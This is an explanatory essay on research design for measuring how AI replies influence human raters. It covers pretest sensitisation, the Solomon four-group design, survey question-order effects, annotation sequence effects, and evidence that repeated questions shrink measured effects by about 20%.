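Researchers can remove K by subtracting the average change in a comparison group that answers twice without reading the reply. But everyone in such a study answers beforehand, so researchers can't tell whether that early answer altered the reply's effect. In 1949 the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed adding two groups that answer only once, at the end. In this *Solomon four-group design*, researchers randomly decide both who answers beforehand and who reads the reply.

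The averages below are from an invented example in which raters score the man's fault from 0 to 10, and half of them read an AI reply that blames him.

| Answers beforehand | Reads the reply | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Yes | No | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| No | Yes | – | 5.2 |
| No | No | – | 4.0 |

The calculations are:

- raw gap: 5.0 − 4.0 = 1.0
- gap net of repetition: 1.0 − (4.2 − 4.0) = 0.8
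- effect of the reply without a first question: 5.2 − 4.0 = 1.2
- change in the effect caused by asking first: 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4

The raters who answered only once, at the end of the session and without reading the reply, averaged 4.0, the same as the other raters did at the start. The passage of time therefore didn't change the average, and the rise from 4.0 to 4.2 comes from answering twice.

Asking first has shrunk the reply's effect by a third. The original equation has no place for this, because it treats A and L as the same whether or not the rater has already answered. It needs an interaction term, I, which here is −0.4:

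average gap = A + L + K + I = 1.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 1.0

In this example, the raw gap of 1.0 is smaller than the reply's effect on people who haven't answered first, even though it includes a repetition effect that makes it larger. In *In randomization we trust?*, McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne (2014) argue that researchers running behaviour-change trials too readily assume that the effects of measurement and treatment simply add together.

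*Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (2023) formally makes a related point about experiments that measure a personal characteristic before the treatment to see whether the treatment's effect depends on it. If everyone answers that question first, researchers can learn nothing from the data alone about the treatment's effects among people who never answered it. They have to assume that asking the question changed little, and they need separate evidence for that assumption.

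Campbell and Stanley recommend analysing the final ratings in a two-by-two table, split by whether people read the reply and whether they were asked the question beforehand. In the invented example, asking first raised final ratings by 0.2 among people who didn't read the reply and lowered them by 0.2 among people who did. These effects cancel out when the groups are combined, so the average final rating is 4.6 both for people who were asked first and for people who weren't. Someone who looked only at those averages would wrongly conclude that asking first made no difference.

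They also warn against a shortcut common in their day. Researchers tested the treated and untreated groups separately, and claimed an effect if only the treated group's change was statistically significant. But a change of 1.0 can be significant and a change of 0.2 not significant even when the difference between them is within the range of chance, so researchers have to test the difference itself.

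The design's main drawback is the number of people it needs. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and the researcher compares only the final ratings. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 1.2-point effect at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs about 44 raters in each of two groups. To have the same chance of detecting the 0.4-point change in that effect, the researcher needs about 780 in each of four groups, or more than 3,000 people.

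### What four-group studies have found

When answering a question changes how people respond to what follows, psychologists call the effect *pretest sensitisation*. The name reflects an early worry that the question would make the treatment stronger. Campbell and Stanley imagine an audience that fills in a 100-item test of anti-Semitism and then watches a film against prejudice. Without the test, some viewers might have enjoyed the film as a love story, but after taking it they could hardly miss the film's message.

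The few published results didn't support this. Most of the studies that Campbell and Stanley cite found no such effect, and the exceptions found the opposite. Solomon himself found that taking a spelling test beforehand made spelling lessons less effective, and another 1949 study suggested that persuasive films persuaded people less if they had answered a questionnaire first.

A later review, *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues, 2011), found ten four-group studies that measured behaviour outside the laboratory and had at least 20 people per group. Their results went in both directions. In a trial among Cherokee women, home visits promoting cervical screening raised reported attendance by 6 percentage points among women interviewed beforehand and by 13 points among the others. This difference resembles the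 shrinkage in the invented example, but chance could easily produce it in groups of about 200.

A Norwegian study of sex education found the opposite. Among students who had completed a questionnaire beforehand, 70% of those who then received the training reported using a condom the last time they had sex, compared with 51% of those who received no training. Among students who hadn't completed the questionnaire, the figures were 43% with training and 52% without. The researchers thought the questionnaire had given students a chance to reflect, which helped the training work. But the result came from a subgroup of 403 students, one of the four groups had only 49 people, and the differences were no longer significant after a year.

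Only one other study in the review showed any sign of an interaction in behaviour, and its analysis was doubtful. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that there were too few good studies to say whether such biases exist. The simpler idea behind K, that measuring people can affect them, has more support. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, a meta-analysis, reaches this conclusion, though it warns about the quality of the studies and the possibility that journals favoured positive results.

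An early question could shrink the treatment's measured effect by causing some of the same change itself. *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)*, a plan for research on this problem, gives the example of trials that use pedometers to measure how much people walk. Wearing one encourages people to walk more, so the untreated group improves too and the treatment appears less effective. In the dog dispute, a rater who has to score the man's fault may reread his account and notice a line about a neighbour. The rater would then learn nothing new from an AI reply that points out the same line.

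These studies are only a rough guide to ratings of AI text. The ten in the 2011 review mostly used long questionnaires and measured reported behaviour weeks or months later, whereas a rater gives an opinion on one question and answers it again within minutes. McCambridge and colleagues note that earlier research had found larger measurement effects on thoughts and feelings than on behaviour, so the fact that their review found almost no interactions is only weak evidence that they are rare for opinions.

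## How earlier questions and items change later answers

The repetition effect comes from answering the same question twice. An earlier question on a different subject, or a text read for an earlier item, can also change a rater's later answers. Survey researchers have studied question-order effects since the 1940s, mostly with *split-ballot experiments*, in which random halves of a sample answer the same questions in different orders.

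### Reporters, unions and abortion

In 1948, 37% of Americans said the United States should let Communist reporters in to send news home. The figure was 73% among people who had just been asked whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. The usual explanation is a *norm of evenhandedness*, meaning that people who have claimed a right for their own side feel they should grant it to the other.

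A 1947 experiment asked whether labour unions and businesses should be allowed to contribute money to political campaigns. When the union question came first, 23% supported union contributions and 24% supported business contributions. When the business question came first, those figures were 16% and 13%. Respondents therefore treated the two groups almost equally in either order, but support for both was higher when the union question came first.

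*Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) repeated this experiment between 2013 and 2015 as part of a project with 25,640 participants in 12 countries. In the United States, asking the question second raised support for business contributions from 37% to 43% and lowered support for union contributions from 43% to 38%. Order made no significant difference in Germany, Norway and Sweden, where people had no clear preference between unions and businesses. This fits the explanation, since people who already treat both sides alike have no need to correct their second answer.

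The effect of the reporters question had shrunk by 1980, but similar effects appeared on other subjects. *Conditional Order Effects* (Smith, 1982) describes a survey about requiring all young people to give a year of service to the nation. 43% of respondents strongly favoured requiring it of men when the question about men came first, compared with 33% when it came after the same question about women.

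In 1979 the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found a different kind of effect. They asked whether abortion should be legal for a married woman who does not want any more children. Fewer people said yes if they had just been asked about abortion where there was a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. The order of the questions made almost no difference to answers about birth defects. The table shows the original result and some of the repetitions by Stark and colleagues.

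| Sample | Agreed when asked first | Agreed after the birth-defect question |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1979 | 60.7% | 48.1% |
| United States, Gallup panel | 65.0% | 54.8% |
| United States, TESS panel | 56.3% | 50.8% |
| Germany, German Internet Panel | 80.2% | 59.6% |
| Denmark | 91.5% | 81.6% |
| Japan | 41.2% | 42.9% |

The effect has replicated well overall, although the difference was not statistically significant in the TESS sample or in Japan. Nobody has explained it satisfactorily. One proposal, *subtraction*, is that people who have just answered a question about birth defects assume the next question is about other reasons for not wanting a child. Another is that wanting no more children seems a weak reason next to a serious defect. Both proposals require people to find a birth defect the more compelling reason, but Danish respondents accepted the two reasons about equally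 often and still showed the effect.

### When answers move together and when they move apart

Researchers call it *assimilation* when an answer moves towards earlier content and *contrast* when it moves away. Suppose a rater who would have scored the man in the dog dispute at 7 first reads about someone who left a dog at the roadside. The rater might then give the man a 5 because he seems mild by comparison (contrast), or a 9 because they are still angry about the abandoned dog (assimilation).

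According to a widely used account by the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless, people assimilate when they include the earlier material in their idea of what they are judging, and contrast when they exclude it or use it as a standard of comparison. A wish to be consistent also produces assimilation, as with the reporters.

When a question about one part of something comes before a question about the whole, people may draw on the first answer for the second or leave it out. Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Schwarz asked students about their dating and about their happiness with life as a whole. The two answers were much more closely related when the dating question came first, presumably because students were already thinking about dating. The link weakened when an introduction presented the questions as a pair, which suggests that students took the general question to be about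 the rest of their lives.

National surveys of marriage and happiness have given less consistent results. Smith's later chapter, *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, reports that among people with very happy marriages, 48% called themselves very happy in general when the general question came first, and 56% did so when it followed the question about marriage. Schuman and Presser's similar experiment produced a conflicting result. *Contrast effects and subtraction in part-whole questions* reports a telephone experiment with 1,699 adults in Oregon and Idaho, in which answers about the state's economy changed when a similar question about the local economy came first.

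Two CBS News polls may show a contrast effect. Frankovic recalls in *Why Question Order Changes Poll Results* that 20% of respondents had a favourable opinion of the Republican senator Bob Dole in January 1995 and 40% did in February. The wording was the same, but the January question followed several about President Clinton, and the February question followed one about Pat Buchanan, whom only 10% viewed favourably. Dole may have looked better beside Buchanan, but the polls were a month apart and CBS had not randomised the order, so some of the change could have been a real shift in opinion.

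With a split ballot, researchers can compare both questions in both positions. In *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects*, Moore (2002) added two patterns, which he called additive and subtractive, to the familiar ones of consistency and contrast. In the invented figures below, 60% say yes to question A and 40% to question B when each comes first.

| Pattern | A when second | B when second | What happens |
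|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 55% | 45% | The answers move closer together |
| Contrast | 65% | 35% | The answers move further apart |
| Additive | 65% | 45% | Both rise |
| Subtractive | 55% | 35% | Both fall |

Order can also push different people in opposite directions. Smith compared confidence in major companies before and after a set of questions about alienation, including whether the rich get richer and the poor get poorer. Among people who agreed with that statement, the share with a great deal of confidence was 23% when the confidence question came first and 12% when it came afterwards. Among people who disagreed, it was 39% either way. In the small group who gave no alienated answers, it was 40% when the confidence question came first and 52% when it came afterwards. The alienation questions seem to have reminded people of what they already believed.

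### How often order matters

Order effects are less common than famous examples make them seem. Smith describes two searches for effects that nobody had planned. In one, Schuman and Presser checked 113 attitude questions whose context happened to vary. Answers to eight differed significantly, and they thought about three of those differences were real. In the other, Smith checked 358 questions from the 1988 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and judged that six had real effects. The searches suggest about one unexpected effect in every 40 to 60 questions.

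That is probably too low, because questions on the same topic usually stayed together in a fixed order, and related questions are the ones most likely to affect each other. Rating tasks consist almost entirely of related questions. A rater may judge fifty replies in a row on the same scale, so a low rate in general surveys doesn't show that the rate is low in rating tasks.

A meta-analysis that Smith cites found that intervening questions generally weakened order effects. Some well-known effects still appeared after a large buffer of unrelated questions. In one of Smith's studies, the alienation questions lowered confidence only in the first of the 13 institutions listed.

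### From one rated text to the next

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for similar effects in existing datasets of ratings by online workers. They tested whether the score a worker gave one item helped to predict the same worker's score for the next:

score = b0 + b1 × previous score + b2 × benchmark score + noise

The benchmark stands for the item's real quality, usually as judged by experts. If b1 is zero, the previous score makes no difference. A positive b1 suggests assimilation, while a negative one suggests contrast or the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect a run of identical answers to end.

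Mathur and colleagues found that a worker's previous answer could push the next one either away from it or toward it. Workers who gave yes-or-no style labels, for example on whether one sentence followed from another, tended to switch labels more than they should have. This was clearest after the researchers excluded workers who had given the same label throughout. Workers who rated translations on a 100-point scale tended to stay close to their previous score. Ratings of emotion in news headlines showed no reliable effect among the better workers, perhaps because they answered six other questions before returning to the same emotion.

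For translations, b1 was only 0.03 among good workers, but this may be an underestimate. The benchmark was the average score of at least 15 workers who had all seen the translations in the same order, so it already included any shift they shared. In a simpler comparison, workers scored a translation 0.18 standard deviations higher after one they had rated well than after one they had rated badly. Averaging 15 workers' scores reduced the difference only to 0.12, because the same preceding translation had influenced them all. This comparison does not control for the translation's own quality, so chance runs of good translations could account for part of the difference.

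The effect was strongest in the first third of the task and much weaker in the last, possibly because workers were still learning to use the scale early on. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, summarises experiments that found a separate drift, in which raters became slightly less likely to call tweets hateful or offensive as the task went on. They also rated a tweet as less hateful when it followed a more hateful one, a contrast effect.

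### Two labels for the same tweet

The order of questions about a single item matters too. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues randomly assigned 917 raters to five layouts for labelling the same 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Three raters labelled each tweet in each layout.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
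| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Raters who went through their tweets twice used each label less on the second pass than other raters did on the first. Fatigue is a likely reason. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is the most common because it needs the fewest clicks.

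Switching the order of the two screens for each tweet made less difference. Raters labelled 29.6% of tweets hateful when the question about hatefulness came first and 28.2% when it came second. Kern and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, with a t statistic of 5.93, but a plain comparison of the two percentages gives a t statistic of only about 2. In an earlier experiment by Beck and co-authors, the same switch had a much larger effect in the same direction, lowering the share from 46.6% to 39.3%.

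The labels for individual tweets often differed between layouts, but this is limited evidence that layout affected the answers, because each layout had its own raters, and two groups of three people would disagree about many tweets even on identical screens. Layout had a modest effect on AI models trained on the labels. For offensive language, models trained on single-screen labels had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) of 0.77, compared with 0.79 to 0.80 for models trained on the other layouts.

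### What raters do before giving a score

An overall score may depend on what the rater has just been looking for. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had one group of raters check AI outputs against a list of errors, such as false statements, repetition and refusals, and then score each output's overall quality from 1 to 5. A second group gave only the overall score, using whatever criteria they thought important. The first group's overall scores correlated more closely with almost every type of error than the second group's did. Hosking and colleagues conclude that the checklist primed the raters.

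That may be right, but the groups also differ in a second way. In the checklist group, the same people marked the errors and gave the scores. If one rater thinks a claim is false and another doesn't, only the first will mark an error and lower the score, which strengthens the correlation even without priming. Researchers could avoid this by comparing each checklist rater's overall scores with errors marked by someone else.

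Across four models and a set of reference answers, average scores differed between the groups by at most 0.13 points. The scores were so close together that the reference answers still fell from third place to last. A checklist can therefore change a ranking while hardly affecting the averages.

Raters' overall impression of a response can also affect how they fill in a checklist about it. Hosking and colleagues included some responses written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant but also as less factual, even though the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. They may have decided that a response was bad and then found more wrong with it.

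Ratings can also change when raters first reflect on their own experience. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, asked 104 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how harmful ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender were. Before seeing any posts, 60 of them read a short scenario on the same theme, discussed their own experience of it with a chatbot, and received a written summary of what they had said. This group's average harm rating was 3.12, compared with 2.78 for the people who went straight to the posts, and its members agreed with each other less.

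Munir and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. They consider the lower agreement evidence against this, since participants who were all trying to please the researchers should have become more alike. But agreement could also fall if only some participants tried to please them. Whatever the cause, a rating that the posts didn't influence can still depend on what came before the posts. Munir and colleagues moved the questions about personal background to the end for the comparison group, and other researchers who want an unprompted first rating could do the same.

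### Only the opening item comes before every exposure

Suppose raters judge 20 family disputes. For each one, they rate how much the writer is at fault, read an AI reply, and rate the writer's fault again. Raters have read one reply before they first rate the second dispute, and 19 before they first rate the twentieth, so earlier replies can affect every first rating except the one for the first dispute.

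This matters most when the replies tend to favor the same side. If the AI nearly always sides with the writer, raters may become more lenient or start to anticipate the next reply. Suppose raters who have seen no replies would give the man in the dog dispute an average score of 7, those who have read any earlier reply would give him 6.5, and both groups would give him 5 after reading the AI's reply to him. The gap is then −2 for raters who start with the dog dispute and −1.5 for everyone else. Most of the ratings given before the AI's reply to him are too low, so that reply appears less influential than it is.

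Researchers can prevent this by collecting all the first ratings before showing any replies, as Teng and colleagues did in their chatbot study. The disputes can still affect one another, since a shocking case may make the next one look mild. Raters also have to judge every dispute twice, and the tweet experiment suggests that their answers may drift the second time even if they read nothing in between. Researchers could measure that drift with a comparison group that rates the disputes twice without seeing replies.

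When the question is about the text, as in form B, researchers can withhold every reveal in the same way. But raters still have to read each reply to score it, so an excellent first reply may affect the score of the next one.

### What random order can repair

Shuffling the items helps only if each rater gets a different order. In the datasets that Mathur and colleagues studied, the researchers had usually shuffled a batch once and shown every worker the same order, which is why averaging over more workers helped so little. If each rater gets a separate order, an item follows different items for different raters. Those preceding items raise some of its ratings and lower others, and these effects largely cancel out in the average.

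Random order makes comparisons between items fairer but does not remove a bias that shifts every item's ratings in the same direction. With 20 disputes in random order, the dog dispute comes first for only one rater in 20. The other 19 have already read at least one reply, so if earlier replies lower first ratings by 0.5, the average first rating for the dog dispute is too low by 0.5 × 19/20, or 0.475. The same is true of the other 19 disputes, so the ranking of the disputes may be correct even though every average is too low.

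Random order lets researchers look for such a shift. With 200 raters, about ten people rate each dispute first. That is too few to judge any one dispute, but researchers can compare all 200 first ratings with later ratings of the same disputes. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 2 points, the average of the first ratings has a standard error of about 0.14, so a shift of 0.5 should be detectable. The shift could also come from something other than the replies. Smith notes that an item often gets its highest or lowest average rating when it comes first, before people have anything to compare it with. To separate the two effects, researchers could have some raters rate the disputes without seeing any replies.

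Showing each rater the items in a different order can also make raters seem to disagree more. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one rater reported giving texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones. Each rater had a different order, so this may explain some of the differences between their scores. A shared order would have hidden the problem by shifting everyone's scores in the same direction. Researchers who treat disagreement as a sign of real differences in opinion need to estimate this extra noise before interpreting the disagreement.

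Some projects can't randomize the order of items. In active learning, a model selects the next item for people to label based on which one would improve the model most. Beck points out that this can create order effects, which researchers have to weigh against the savings in labelling costs.

Shuffling the items does not correct individual scores. Mathur and colleagues expected the rankings of translation systems in their data to be reasonably safe from order effects, because each system's output appeared in many positions. They were more worried about the scores of individual translations, which other researchers use to analyse errors and train automatic metrics.

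## Whether answering first distorts the second answer

Every rater in a pre-post design answers the same question once before giving the second rating, no matter how researchers order the items. The older four-group studies had mixed results and measured behaviour more often than opinion. Political scientists have since run larger tests on opinions, and their results are more relevant to ratings.

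### Priming, consistency and guessing the purpose

Jordan and colleagues describe three fears that have kept researchers from asking a question twice. One is that the first answer primes the rater. A rater who has just scored the man's fault in the dog dispute may read the AI reply mainly for what it implies about fault, or may already have thought of the points it makes.

Answering first can also create *consistency pressure*, the wish to stand by an answer one has already given. Suppose a rater first answers 7, and the reply then persuades them that 4 is right. They may still answer 5 to avoid seeming fickle, or because a three-point change would mean admitting that the 7 was careless.

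The last is a *demand effect*, in which people guess what the researcher wants and answer accordingly. A rater who sees the same question again right after an AI reply may conclude that the researcher expects a change and overstate theirs, answering 4 when the reply has only moved them to 5.

Pressure to be consistent makes the gap between the two answers smaller, guessing the study's purpose usually makes it larger, and priming can do either. These influences can cancel out, so a study may find the same average effect with and without a first question even if the first question changed many raters' second answers.

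### How a first answer improves precision

Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested these fears in six survey experiments that compared repeated questions with post-only designs. The two approaches tended to give the same results, and repeating the question made the estimates much more precise. They calculate that a post-only design needs about 1,000 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, while a design that also asks the question beforehand needs between 200 and 600.

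The saving comes from differences between people that have nothing to do with the treatment. Some raters are harsh and others lenient, and a post-only design has to find the effect of the AI reply amid all that variation. If everyone has given a first rating, analysis of covariance can remove the part of that variation which the first ratings predict:

variance left = (1 − ρ²) × original variance

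ρ is the correlation between first and second ratings within a group. If ρ is 0.8, the remaining variance is 1 − 0.8², or 36% of the original, so 360 raters who answer twice give about the same precision as 1,000 who answer once. The standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty, is proportional to the square root of the variance, so it falls by 40% for the same number of raters.

The table compares this adjustment with simply subtracting the first rating from the second, assuming both ratings have the same spread.

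| Correlation between ratings | Variance left after adjusting | Raters needed to match 1,000 | Variance left after subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 910 | 140% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 750 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 360 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 190 | 20% |

The range of 200 to 600 respondents corresponds to correlations between about 0.89 and 0.63.

Clifford and colleagues recommended asking twice whenever possible, and by January 2025 at least 88 studies had cited their paper to justify a repeated design. But the evidence that repetition causes no bias was weaker than the evidence that it improves precision, because a change in an effect is much harder to detect than the effect itself.

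Liu and Zhang demonstrated the problem with data from one of the six experiments, in which 453 people rated their support for spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in random order. The wording changed support by about 0.28 points on a three-point scale. Liu and Zhang then altered the data by subtracting 0.20 points from the second answers of everyone who had seen "welfare" first. A standard test still detected no significant carryover, even though the added distortion was more than two-thirds the size of the wording effect.

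### Thirteen thousand respondents

In summer 2024, Jordan and colleagues ran a much larger test with 13,163 American adults. About 4,000 came from AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits randomly selected households, and the rest from the online survey services Prolific and Lucid. Everyone took part in six experiments. For each person, the researchers randomly chose two to run as post-only and four to run with repeated questions.

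In three of the experiments, respondents answered the same question before and after receiving some information, as in the dog dispute. In one, half the respondents were told that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the federal budget, and the outcome was support for spending on it. In another, half were told that Democrats tend to favour importing prescription drugs from Canada and Republicans tend to oppose it, and the outcome was how far this drove the two parties' supporters apart. In the third, people received either a favourable or an unfavourable message about genetically modified organisms (GMOs). Each experiment also had a post-only version, so each amounts to a four-group design.

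The table gives the effects on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Experiment | Sample | Effect when asked once | Effect when asked twice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid | AmeriSpeak | 0.089 | 0.065 | −26% |
| Foreign aid | Prolific | 0.111 | 0.068 | −39% |
| Foreign aid | Lucid | 0.063 | 0.056 | −12% |
| Drug imports | AmeriSpeak | 0.125 | 0.055 | −56% |
| Drug imports | Prolific | 0.096 | 0.072 | −25% |
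| Drug imports | Lucid | 0.110 | 0.077 | −30% |
| GMOs | AmeriSpeak | 0.162 | 0.129 | −20% |
| GMOs | Prolific | 0.180 | 0.162 | −10% |
| GMOs | Lucid | 0.144 | 0.124 | −14% |

All nine effects were smaller when people had answered beforehand. Only three of the differences were statistically significant on their own, which helps explain why smaller studies had missed the pattern. The pooled reduction across all nine was 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 32%.

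The other three experiments asked each person two versions of a question in turn. They compared welfare with assistance to the poor, affirmative action for women with affirmative action for racial minorities, and an addiction clinic a quarter of a mile away with one two miles away. The effect was smaller with repeated questions in seven of nine comparisons. Both exceptions came from the clinic experiment, where the effect hardly changed in the Lucid sample and rose from 0.071 to 0.126 in the Prolific sample.

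Of the 18 comparisons, 16 showed a smaller effect in the repeated design. The pooled reduction was 20.0%, with a confidence interval from 11.5% to 28.5%. The plain average of the effects also falls by about 20%, from 0.118 to 0.094, so the result doesn't depend on the pooling method.

In samples of equal size, asking twice also lowered the standard error by a median of 49% across all 18 comparisons. For the nine that repeated the same question, the median was 41%, about the reduction expected from the formula for a correlation of 0.8.

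Whether the added precision is worth a 20% bias depends on the sample size. Jordan and colleagues simulated a true effect of 0.20 standard deviations, assuming that asking twice shrinks the estimate by 20% and halves its standard error. With about 400 respondents, the post-only estimate missed the true value by 0.079 on average and was statistically significant in 52% of simulations. Asking twice reduced the average error to 0.052 and produced a significant estimate in 89% of simulations. With about 1,600 respondents, the average errors were almost equal (0.040 for post-only and 0.041 for asking twice). More respondents reduce noise but not bias, so in still larger studies the post-only design is better for estimating the size of the effect.

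Jordan and colleagues therefore still favoured repeated questions, though they later became slightly more cautious. Their February 2025 draft recommended the design for most applications, while the revised version, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, recommended it for "many". Liu and Zhang, who cite a 2026 version, still give the reduction as roughly 20%.

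### When the gap is too small

A political scientist who wants to know whether a message works can often accept a 20% reduction in the measured effect. The bias matters more to a researcher who reports the gap between the first and second answers as a measure of how much an AI text influences raters, because the gap may understate that influence.

Suppose five raters would each lower their rating of the man's fault by two points after reading the AI reply if answering first had no effect. If one of them repeats the first rating and the other four drop by two points, the average change is −1.6 instead of −2. The average is also −1.6 if all five lower their ratings by only 1.6 points. In both cases the researcher would underestimate how much the reply sways people who haven't already given a rating.

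Dividing every gap by 0.8 to correct for this would be a mistake, because the reductions in the table range from 10% to 56% and nobody has measured the reduction for ratings of AI replies. Still, a 20% reduction can't make a large influence look negligible. Consistency pressure would have to be much stronger to shrink a two-point shift to nearly zero.

Consistency pressure can also make a study look more reliable than it is. Raters who repeat their first answer raise the correlation between the two ratings, which lowers the standard error as well as the measured effect. A narrow confidence interval may therefore partly reflect raters repeating their first answers, and it does not rule out this bias.

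### How far apart to place the two questions

Researchers often put the two questions at opposite ends of a survey, or weeks apart, hoping people will forget their first answer. Jordan and colleagues tested this by randomly varying how much material separated the questions, from nothing to about 20 survey items.

Putting more items between the two questions didn't reduce the bias. Each extra item made the measured effect slightly smaller, by 1.2% to 1.4% of the average effect. Jordan and colleagues treat this as negligible, but over ten items it would add up to 12% to 14%, which is not small compared with an overall reduction of 20%. They also point out that people whose two questions were far apart had usually seen other repeated questions in between, and may have answered differently because they had noticed the pattern. The result therefore shows that closely spaced questions worked about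 as well as distant ones in these surveys, but not that distance itself does harm.

Most people finished the surveys in five to ten minutes, which is similar to the interval in many rating tasks but too short to show what happens when raters return the next day. Jordan and colleagues still suggest putting unrelated material between the questions where there is room, because they suspect that remembering the first answer contributes to the bias.

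They based this suspicion on how respondents in the first three experiments answered when asked whether their view had changed since earlier in the survey. About 70% had given the same answer both times. Among the rest, only 39% correctly reported the direction of their change, half said their view hadn't changed, and 11% reported a change in the wrong direction. Many people evidently didn't know what their earlier answer was, so they couldn't have matched it on purpose.

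The treatment effect was 54% smaller than in the post-only design among people who correctly reported whether their answer had changed, and only 2% smaller among people who reported this incorrectly. The comparison is badly skewed, so the gap is weaker evidence for consistency pressure than it looks. About 83% of the "correct" group had given the same answer twice and said so. The group therefore consists mostly of people whom the treatment didn't move, and its average effect would be small even if nobody felt any pressure. Jordan and colleagues call the analysis suggestive and warn about this kind of selection.

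Noise limits consistency too. PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23 flip rate* reports on a 2026 paper by Libby Jenke and Gary King, drawing on evidence from 59 surveys. Roughly 23% of respondents gave a different answer when asked the identical question twice in the same survey. In the foreign aid experiment, 24% of people changed their answer, even though half of them had learned the true size of the budget. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a scale with more options leaves more room for change, but both suggest that people's urge to be consistent, or their ability to act on it, is limited.

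### When asking again enlarges the effect

Answering first can also inflate the measured effect. Pollsters sometimes ask for an opinion, present several arguments one at a time, and repeat the question after each. In 2021 political scientists compared this procedure with a post-only design in an experiment on drug prices with about 2,000 Americans. One argument was that letting the government negotiate prices could limit access to new drugs. It lowered support for negotiation by 23 percentage points among people who answered once, and by 51 points among people who had answered beforehand.

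A companion experiment on statehood for Washington, D.C. produced a difference in the same direction. An argument about corruption lowered support by 2 points in the post-only design and by 9 points in the repeated one, although that difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

Respondents who are asked the same question twice may assume they are meant to take the new argument into account, and so report what they think of the argument more than what they think of the policy. The surveys by Jordan and colleagues mixed six experiments on different subjects with some questions about American football, which probably made the purpose harder to guess. That might explain why their effects shrank instead of growing, but no experiment has varied how obvious the purpose is while keeping everything else the same.

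### Asking about the respondent beforehand

Researchers also disagree about whether to ask respondents about their own characteristics before they see the AI text. To find out whether an AI reply affects dog owners differently, a researcher has to ask who owns a dog. Asking beforehand may prime respondents to think about the characteristic, but asking afterwards is risky if the reply could change it, as it might change how strongly people identify with a group.

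Such a question can shrink an effect by changing the comparison group, as pedometers can in walking trials. Suppose an AI reply that emphasizes how distressed the dog would have been raises dog owners' average rating of the man's fault from 7 to 8. If the researcher first asks the owners about their pets, those who don't see the reply may think about the dog's distress anyway and average 7.5. Those who read it still average 8, so the measured effect falls from 1 point to 0.5.

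Samara Klar, Thomas Leeper and Joshua Robison argued in *Studying Identities with Experiments* (2020) that researchers who study identities such as race and gender are often right to ask about them afterwards, because of this danger. Geoffrey Sheagley and Scott Clifford then tested the effect of asking beforehand and reported the result in the title of their 2025 paper, *No Evidence that Measuring Moderators Alters Treatment Effects*. (A moderator is a characteristic on which the size of an effect depends.)

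These positions may be compatible. Early questions may be harmless in most experiments but still distort results when the treatment works by making people think about the identity they have just reported. The wording may matter too. In *Measuring racial attitudes pre-treatment in survey experiments*, Christiani, Kelly and Morgan compare asking three different sets of questions about racial attitudes with asking none, because blunt questions could prime those attitudes in every group, including the control group.

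In most rating studies, a short question about age or pet ownership seems unlikely to change later ratings much. Munir and colleagues found higher harm ratings after raters had discussed their own experience with a chatbot, but such a discussion is a far stronger prompt than ticking a box.

### From policy opinions to ratings of text

The survey results apply best to form A, where raters judge a case before and after reading an AI text. The foreign aid experiment has the same structure, with a sentence about the budget in place of the AI reply. Many raters are experienced online workers, but the results are probably still relevant to them. The median AmeriSpeak respondent had completed two surveys in the past month, and the median Prolific respondent at least 30, but Jordan and colleagues found no consistent difference in bias between people who took many surveys and people who took few.

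However, opinions about a stranger's quarrel differ from opinions about foreign aid, because most people already have some attitude to government spending, whereas a rater forms a view of the man and the dog on the spot. The first rating may then matter more, because it is the only opinion the rater has to draw on, or less, because the rater isn't attached to it. The answer format could also matter, since a rater who has typed a single number from 0 to 10 may find it easy to remember and repeat.

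Rating tasks also make the purpose much more obvious. Respondents in the political surveys saw at most four repeated questions. A rater who judges 20 disputes, each before and after an AI reply, will understand the routine by the third or fourth. Some raters may treat the second rating as a test of whether they noticed the reply's argument, and others may simply enter the same number twice. Raters who know a second question is coming might also give a cautious first rating so that they can adjust it later. The survey results are of little help in predicting the net effect of these habits.

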